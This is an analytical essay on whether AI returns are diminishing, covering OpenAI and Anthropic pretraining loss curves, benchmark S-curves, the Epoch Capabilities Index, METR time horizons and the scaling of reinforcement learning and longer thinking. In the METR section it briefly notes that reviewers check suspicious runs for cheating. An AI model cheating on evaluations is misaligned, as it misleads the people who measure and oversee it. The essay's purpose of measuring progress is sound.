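*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum reply to METR, gives a more detailed account along the same lines. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In those two years, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining. Once it had solved its problems, it could apply all the accumulated research together, then do a few successively larger runs on chips it had not been able to exploit earlier. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have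 been long enough for this. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this is what happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation has to be more convincing than this one.

If the account is right, the average slope since GPT-4 is a better guide to the future than the slope in 2026, because a company can clear a backlog only once. From March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761, or about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice the rate METR fitted to the years before the break and about a quarter of the rate after it.

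### Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures

Microsoft soon reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which it tested on the same code with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that this was close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are directly comparable because Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

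A single model can't show when progress sped up, but it is some evidence against one suspicion about OpenAI's curve, which is that OpenAI's newer models might do well on the company's code because their training data contains similar material. Microsoft presumably did not train MAI-2 on OpenAI's internal code, and the model still reached a loss far below the 0.90 at which OpenAI had been stuck.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve in reply to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 scaling study. These are some of the values, as 凤凰网 reports them:

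| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
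| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic has not released the three internal models. The one with the lowest loss is the strongest model it uses in its own work. The internal model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, so the public products were about a month behind the internal models.

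Anthropic's 0.237 for Claude and OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra cannot be compared directly. Each company tests on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, and some code is easier to predict. The units may also differ. Suppose a model's total loss over a file is 200. If the tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, the average loss is 0.8 per token. If it splits the file into 200 longer tokens, the average is 1.0, although the model has predicted the file equally well. Measuring per byte changes the numbers even more. OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms and average over tokens. If its code averaged four bytes per token, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would become 0.27 bits per byte, close to Anthropic's range. Suleyman suggested for this reason that companies report bits per byte in future, but they would also need to test on the same text.

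*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. A different unit stretches or shrinks a whole curve but does not change the date at which it bends or how many times steeper it becomes.

On that comparison, Anthropic's rate of improvement appears to have risen much less than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by about 0.025 a year from then to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.031 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Ending instead with the internal model of November gives 0.043, but this overstates the speed because it compares a released model with an unreleased one. The latest rate is therefore between about 1.7 and 2.4 times the early rate, compared with seven times at OpenAI. This is a milder change than 凤凰网 suggests when it describes Anthropic's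 curve as plunging in 2026.

The two companies' total improvements are more alike. Between the models they released in March 2023 and their latest internal ones, the loss fell by 28% at Anthropic and by 20% at OpenAI. These percentages don't depend on the unit of loss, but they do depend on how predictable each company's test code is. OpenAI seems to have made the same kind of progress as Anthropic, but in one rush rather than steadily. This fits a backlog of improvements at OpenAI better than a sudden change in how fast pretraining improves everywhere.

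These figures contradict the claim that pretraining had reached its limit by 2025. If the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's test code had been near 0.90, no later model could have reached 0.76 or 0.73. Outsiders were right that OpenAI's base models were no longer getting much better, but they wrongly concluded from one company's releases that pretraining itself had reached its limit.

### How much is left above an unknown floor

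The curves don't show how close pretraining is to its limit now unless the floor is known, and OpenAI says it does not know the floor of its test code. If the floor is 0.5, GPT-3.5 had a reducible loss of 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.76 − 0.5 = 0.26, which is 53% of GPT-3.5's. The next table repeats this calculation for other floors. It also shows how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining reducible loss the internal model has removed, and how much extra compute the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have required with unchanged methods. The compute estimate uses the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla law.

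| Floor | Reducible loss left since GPT-3.5 | Removed by the internal model | Compute needed from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 4% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 53% | 11% | 11 times |
| 0.7 | 21% | 48% | about 800 times |

Four years of work have removed less than a quarter of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0, but almost four fifths if it is 0.7, in which case a single further model has halved the rest. The measured losses are the same in every row. The compute column is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from a general mixture of text and a different floor would normally change it.

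Code is partly unpredictable, so the floor on loss is above zero, and it cannot be above 0.732, the lowest loss a model has reached. OpenAI expects to build models with losses between 0.68 and 0.70, so it assumes the floor is lower still, and it could be far below that. The curve must flatten as models approach the floor, but OpenAI expects each small reduction in loss to be worth more by then.

### How far to trust the shape

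Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. This makes each figure less precise, but every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or hard selection affects them all similarly. The difference of 0.14 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 could well be.

The test's narrowness is a more serious problem than its size. The curve covers only one company's code, and a model trained on more code gets better at predicting code, whether or not it improves at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges that loss on code is a poor guide to the general ability of its oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what they were trained on. The same effect could explain part of the fall in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training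 mix as an example of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. The same models' losses on ordinary prose would show how general the improvement is.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many entries, and a larger vocabulary generally means fewer and longer tokens. As in the example of the file, longer tokens raise the loss per token. An uncorrected chart would therefore understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the tokenizer change would account for part of the apparent standstill. It cannot explain the fall in 2026, because that came long afterwards. MAI-2, which uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models, also had a much lower loss than GPT-4o.

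Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. The other companies' figures limit how much an artefact could explain. Loss has fallen well below its 2025 level on two unrelated bodies of code, and results from Microsoft's model confirm part of the fall on OpenAI's own test. But the sharp bend in early 2026 appears only in OpenAI's data, so the evidence for a sevenfold acceleration is much weaker than the evidence that loss is falling.

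The most important omission for judging diminishing returns is training compute. Raschka thinks the curve confirms that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would like to see it plotted against compute instead of dates. A chart by date combines the size of the runs, the quality of the methods and the companies' decisions about what to release and when. If OpenAI used hundreds of times more compute in 2026, the steep fall would be compatible with very poor returns. If it used only a few times more, better methods would explain most of the fall. The second case seems closer to the truth at Anthropic, which says that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, but neither company has published the compute behind each point. With those figures, researchers could fit a scaling law to the models people actually use and roughly estimate the floor.

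The next few models will help to distinguish a backlog from a lasting acceleration. OpenAI's internal model has a loss of 0.732. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will reach 0.70 in about February 2027. If it falls by 0.04 a year, the average since GPT-4, it will reach 0.70 in about September 2027. If it falls at the rate before the break, it will get there in spring 2028. Reaching 0.70 late would not prove that returns had run out, because companies may also slow down deliberately. For example, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

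## Whether lower loss still buys more ability

Test scores obscure the link between loss and usefulness because they often stay near zero for a long time, climb quickly and then flatten, even while loss falls at a steady rate.

### How a smooth fall in loss becomes an S-curve

Suppose a task consists of n steps, each with one right answer, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the right steps. The loss on those steps is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so the chance is exp(−n × loss). The table shows this chance for tasks of 50 and 500 steps, with the loss halving from one row to the next.

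| Loss per step | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0% |
| 0.025 | 29% | 0.0004% |
| 0.0125 | 54% | 0.2% |
| 0.0063 | 73% | 4% |
| 0.0031 | 86% | 21% |

On the short task, the first halving of the loss adds less than one percentage point, the fourth adds 25 and the sixth adds 12. The score has to flatten as it approaches 100%, but the last halving still removes nearly half of the remaining failures. The same model is just beginning to succeed at the long task, so someone who tested only the short one would wrongly conclude that progress was running out.

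The length of task that the model completes half the time has no such maximum. In this example, it equals 0.69 divided by the loss, so it doubles with each row as the loss halves. But the returns to compute still diminish. If the loss on these steps falls with compute the way the reducible loss does in the corrected Chinchilla law, each row takes about 49 times as much compute as the row before.

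The flat start of an S-curve can mislead as much as the flat top. A tester who set a hundred 500-step problems would probably see no successes in the first five rows of the table, then about 4 in the sixth and about 21 in the seventh. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called such sudden improvements emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many might be artefacts of the scoring, since a test that requires a perfect answer hides gradual improvement. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) review the research since then and conclude that better metrics remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. In one of the studies they cite, as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. The table is therefore an idealised case, and results on many real tests follow less regular curves.

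### A wall on one exam

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, as a function of training compute. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 operations and levels off near 95%. Shukla concluded that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. That figure applies to only part of the curve, because the essay's more detailed results show gains per tenfold increase of about 12 points at 10^25 operations, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27.

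Shukla anchored the curve to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, which is too few to test its shape. The curve's exponent of 0.34 is the Chinchilla law's exponent for parameters. The law's exponent for compute is about half as large, below the range of 0.26 to 0.42 that Shukla used for the uncertainty band.

Even a curve that fit MMLU-Pro scores perfectly would mainly describe the test. Scores must flatten as they approach 100%, or a slightly lower ceiling if some questions have faulty answers. Shukla treats 90% as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence and doubts that the last five points separate a chimpanzee from a human. But going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes. On a job that requires ten correct answers in a row, it raises the chance of success from 35% to 60%.

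The essay also estimated that the leading models of 2025 had reached about 90% of the maximum achievable performance on general benchmarks, and predicted that the next generation would be only marginally better. Results on ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, contradict that prediction. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

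Models reached high scores on the third version even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The software around the model accounts for the gap of roughly 30 points between Astra's two scores, so every score depends on both the model and its software.

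These results refute the idea that a near-perfect exam score means the technology has little room left to improve. They do not refute Shukla's narrower claim that larger training runs alone bring little. Shukla's essay expected further gains from longer thinking and better training after pretraining, and both contributed to the models of 2026.

### Abilities that appeared at particular losses

Jakub Pachocki is much more optimistic in the essay that accompanied OpenAI's loss figures. He argues that new abilities appeared as the loss reached certain levels. At a loss of about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of reasoning written out step by step, which led OpenAI to train that skill directly. Below 0.8, models became far more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics. After more than a year of giving its models open mathematical problems,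 OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

Pachocki also expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor. Long tasks show how this could happen. Cutting the loss per step from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the length of task a model completes half the time from 35 steps to 69. A further cut half that size, to 0.005, raises it to 139.

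The size of the leaps would depend on the unknown floor. If task length grows in inverse proportion to the reducible loss on OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would lengthen tasks by about 30% with a floor of 0.5, and more than double them with a floor of 0.65. The real relation is probably less simple, because much of the remaining loss may come from choices that do not affect whether a program works, such as the wording of a comment.

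A more basic problem is that over the same years developers also changed the training data, expanded reinforcement learning, let models think for longer and gave them better tools. Comparing abilities with falling losses therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from lower loss.

One pair of OpenAI models helps separate the effect of lower loss from other causes of improvement. GPT-4 and the base model of o1 had almost the same loss, but METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. This tenfold gain must have come almost entirely from something other than lower loss. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases ability without reducing perplexity.

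GPT-4.5, however, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and did much better on graduate-level science questions, without the reasoning training that o1 received. Lower loss therefore probably still improves ability, but it is only one of several ways to do so.

More controlled experiments support the link. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose 2025 study Lourie and colleagues rely on, found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their pretraining loss is the same, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. OpenAI surely changed its data between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same ability may appear at a different loss in each model. The finding supports using loss to measure progress within one training recipe, but it gives less support to fixed thresholds.

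The thresholds are also hard to refute. Pachocki chose them after seeing what the models could do, and acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The essay predicts further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not name any, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base offers a better test, because its loss on OpenAI's code is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If the two models still differed widely in ability after the same later training, loss on code would be a poor guide to what a model can do.

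Some older models reached lower loss on a test without becoming more accurate on it. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested the OPT and Pythia families, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On MMLU's mathematics questions, accuracy stayed between 19% and 20% across a 240-fold range of size, while loss fell by 31%, from 3.1 to 2.1. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31% over the same range. Marín concludes that models of this kind gain little on knowledge-intensive tasks from growing beyond 1 to 2 billion parameters.

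The experiments date from January 2024 and used models that were already old. The word "ceiling" is also misleading for a score below the 25% that guessing would give. If the loss is for the correct answer, as Marín's formula suggests, the models gave that answer a typical probability of 4.5% at first and 12% at the end. Spreading the probability evenly over the four letters would give it 25%. The models were apparently still learning the format of the test, so they had not reached the point where the S-curve starts to climb. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was larger and had far more training data, was well past that point in 2022. Marín's result is still a useful warning that loss can fall by almost a third without any visible effect on a task someone cares about.

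### Joining many tests into one scale

Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to fill up within one to three years, so no single test can follow progress for long. Its answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks using a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. The Epoch AI methodology gives each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

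expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with ability around that point. A fitting program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores, not release dates or compute. Models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark. If some have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, which puts models tested on only one of them on the same scale.

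Two benchmarks in the index, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have about the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. At a steady 14 points a year, that would take 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Scores on a benchmark can therefore rise from 20% to 80% within a year without any acceleration in AI progress.

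A single scale makes sense only if models rank in broadly the same order on different tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. These correlations are high enough to justify an average, but a model can still be strong in one area and weak in another.

The index has risen faster in recent years. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026 Data*, a secondhand report, puts the rise at about 8 points a year before 2024 and 15.5 by May 2026. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. None of these figures suggests a slowdown, but the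 gap between 14 and 16.4 is not good evidence of further acceleration, because the periods and the sets of tests differ.

Epoch AI set the ECI's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, two models released about 14 months apart. Under the ECI's formula, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a test (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor that is fixed for that test. At 14 points a year, the odds grow about 19-fold a year on ARC-AGI and threefold on WeirdML. A straight line on the ECI means that the odds keep multiplying at the same rate.

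A straight line on the ECI does not mean that AI becomes more useful by the same amount each year. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began. If Epoch AI published 2^(ECI/5) instead, the same test results would make an exponential curve, and if it published the logarithm of the ECI, they would make a curve that slows down. All three scales would predict the same test scores. The straight line therefore does not refute the claim that returns are diminishing, especially since developers have multiplied their inputs to keep it straight.

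Epoch AI points out that changes in the slope are more informative. Converting points to time horizons gives a rough check on the acceleration. At 8 points a year, the horizon should triple each year, and at 15.5 it should grow eight- to ninefold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's own data, estimates annual growth of about threefold before 2024 and tenfold since. The two measures cover some of the same models, so they are not fully independent, but both show progress speeding up at the same time and by roughly the same amount.

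### METR's longer tasks

The time horizon measures ability in human working time instead of an arbitrary unit. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, which is partly why an evaluation takes one to two weeks.

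The method needs tasks that the best models fail, and by early 2026 METR was running short of them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could set an upper limit. After adding Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

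Kinniment and colleagues responded in November 2026 with an update that introduced a new suite, under a title that pairs rapid improvement with harder measurement. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, but since 2024 they have doubled about every four. Some abilities have kept growing exponentially on the suite's longer tasks. Results were weaker on its more open-ended tasks relevant to AI research, where models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results.

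Human times are also less certain for longer tasks, because few people attempt each task, some attempts fail, and METR has to estimate the time for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more certain than any single model's horizon. It remains untested whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

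### Success at real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. Models do worse at ordinary work, which is less neatly defined. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between AI agents' estimated abilities and their performance in real work is large and growing. From data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR bases task lengths on how long people new to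 the project take. An expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster, but that would not account for the whole gap.

The OpenAI data look much better at a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The last two rows of the table extend these figures to other task lengths, assuming that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the length doubles.

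| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length with 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Length with 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they are only a rough guide, though the one for October agrees with Naam's. If they are roughly right, the length of task that agents complete half the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they complete reliably hardly changed. This would explain why OpenAI reports rapid progress and Naam slow progress from similar data. Both could also be misjudging the pace, because researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the tasks became harder, the success rates understate progress.

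Length is also a poor measure of difficulty for this kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. In METR's data on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a 50% success rate can therefore be reliable at some tasks and unable to do others of similar length.

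## Returns to reinforcement learning and to longer thinking

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and o3, so most of the progress in those years came from reinforcement learning and from letting models think for longer before they answer. Both bring large gains at first. How long the gains last depends on the tasks, the training method and the base model.

### How a model learns from checkable tasks

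The RL behind reasoning models needs tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the model attempts each problem 16 times, writing out its reasoning before it gives an answer. The training program gives each attempt a reward, then subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts. If a correct attempt earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a value of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

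If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will have at least one success in 81% of groups of 16 attempts. This falls to 15% if it solves the problem one time in a hundred, and to 1.6% if it solves it one time in a thousand. RL is therefore most efficient on tasks the model can already do some of the time.

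This also explains how ability can rise while pretraining loss stays the same. Developers measure that loss on the base model, before RL begins. A good predictor of text must assign some probability to careless and mistaken reasoning, because people write a lot of it. RL shifts probability towards reasoning that works. If a base model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts and RL raises this to 90%, the resulting model is much more useful, but the pretraining loss is unchanged. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities, and RL as one of several ways to draw them out.

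### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic measured this effect by comparing models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table uses figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家, and the Claude losses come from Anthropic's published curve. The two companies' losses are not comparable with each other.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
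|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that is roughly a year and a half of progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

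The same figures are weak evidence of diminishing returns. The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, although the RL in the first reasoning models probably took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. From o1 to o3, RL compute rose more than tenfold, but the score rose by only 6.5 points. However, o1 also thinks at length before answering, while GPT-4o answers at once, so the 15.5 points overstate the gain from RL alone.

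Toby Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. When both used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, which the older model could not have used productively. RL teaches the model to use the extra tokens, so the gains from RL and from longer thinking are hard to separate.

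The timing of the general speed-up in AI fits this account only loosely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to RL. OpenAI didn't announce o1 until that September, so reasoning models can explain the change only if the estimated date is some months too early. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, which fits better.

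### The S-curve of a training run

Until late 2025, RL had no public counterpart to the scaling laws for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) looking for one. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems they had set aside. Its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, followed an S-curve:

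R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after the run has used compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Khatri and colleagues measured a B of about 2 for their best recipe. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 9 times the compute, and going from 90% to 99% takes another 3.3 times. Close to the ceiling, 1.4 times the compute halves the remaining distance, whereas pretraining needs about 49 times the compute to halve the reducible loss under the corrected Chinchilla law. An RL run with a fixed model and fixed problems therefore gains a lot from added compute at first and then almost nothing, after which further progress depends on raising the ceiling, A.

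The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and predicting the second half. The prediction was close, which is good evidence that the curve can forecast the results of doubling compute, but weaker evidence about the asymptote, which no finite run reaches. Three repetitions of a smaller run gave asymptotes within about 0.02 of each other.

Several choices moved the asymptote by much more than that. The most surprising was the numerical precision of the model's last layer. One program generates the model's attempts and another updates its parameters, and rounding makes the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training method relies on the ratio between these probabilities, so small errors disturb it. When the researchers had both programs use more precise arithmetic in the last layer, the fitted asymptote rose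 from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who had seen only the earlier curve could have mistaken the effect of a numerical error for the limit of RL.

A different formula for weighting the attempts also raised the ceiling considerably, as did dropping problems from which the model could learn nothing and allowing answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. Larger batches, in which the model attempts more problems before each update, raised it too. Longer answers and larger batches slowed the early part of the run, so a short experiment would have made the worse option look better. Most other refinements only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. Once the researchers had combined the best choices, undoing any one of them made little difference to the ceiling, which suggests that the choices partly compensate for one another.

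Using a larger model gave the clearest improvement. Llama 4 Scout, which contains 16 specialised sub-networks and uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model. It surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The ceiling for RL therefore depends on the pretrained model.

These results come from small models and mostly from mathematics. The test problems also resembled the training problems. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the 1,000 problems was still rising.

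### The price of longer thinking

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by spending more compute on each question. The simplest way is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning. Ord found that scores often rise from about 20% to about 80% when a model uses 100 times as many tokens. OpenAI's o1 made this gain on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved at a similar rate, as did several OpenAI models on the first version of ARC-AGI. In other cases, scores levelled off below 80% or rose more slowly.

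If the score follows an S-curve, each tenfold increase in thinking multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. The table extends this beyond the range Ord observed, to show how the amount of thinking needed for a further gain changes.

| Compute per question | Score | Extra compute per added percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | |
| 10 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 80% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 64 |
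| 10,000 | 98% | about 2,100 |

A customer might gladly pay for the second row and perhaps the third, but only a very valuable question would justify the last. A developer pays for training once, but this cost recurs with every question. Ord points out that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so using 30 times as many tokens is a serious expense.

Another way to use compute is to let the model try several times. If it succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 14 attempts to have an even chance and 45 attempts to reach 90%. At a success rate of one in 10,000, it needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance. Repetition doesn't help with tasks the model always fails. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among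 the wrong ones, which is easy for a computer-checked proof and hard for a business plan.

METR has tried to measure in dollars the returns to spending on open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made more than 20 times as fast. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that a further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no improvement distinguishable from random noise. METR calls the budget at which a person and an AI agent provide equal value the expenditure horizon, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300.

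On this task, the agents were worth using on small budgets, but their returns fell faster than people's. Progress on the task is hard to show because the volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements. The models are also no longer the latest, and the differences between them suggest that a better model can use a larger budget before its returns run out.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

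Ord's main argument is about how much compute it takes to improve a model through further RL. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME score, one over a hundredfold increase in RL compute and the other over a hundredfold increase in inference compute. More inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart that included o3 showed a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, roughly the same slope.

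Ord concludes that using ten times the RL compute improves performance about as much as letting a model think three times as long. Comparisons between successive OpenAI models are consistent with this. At equal performance, o3 used about a third as many tokens as o1, and GPT-5 used about a third as many as o3.

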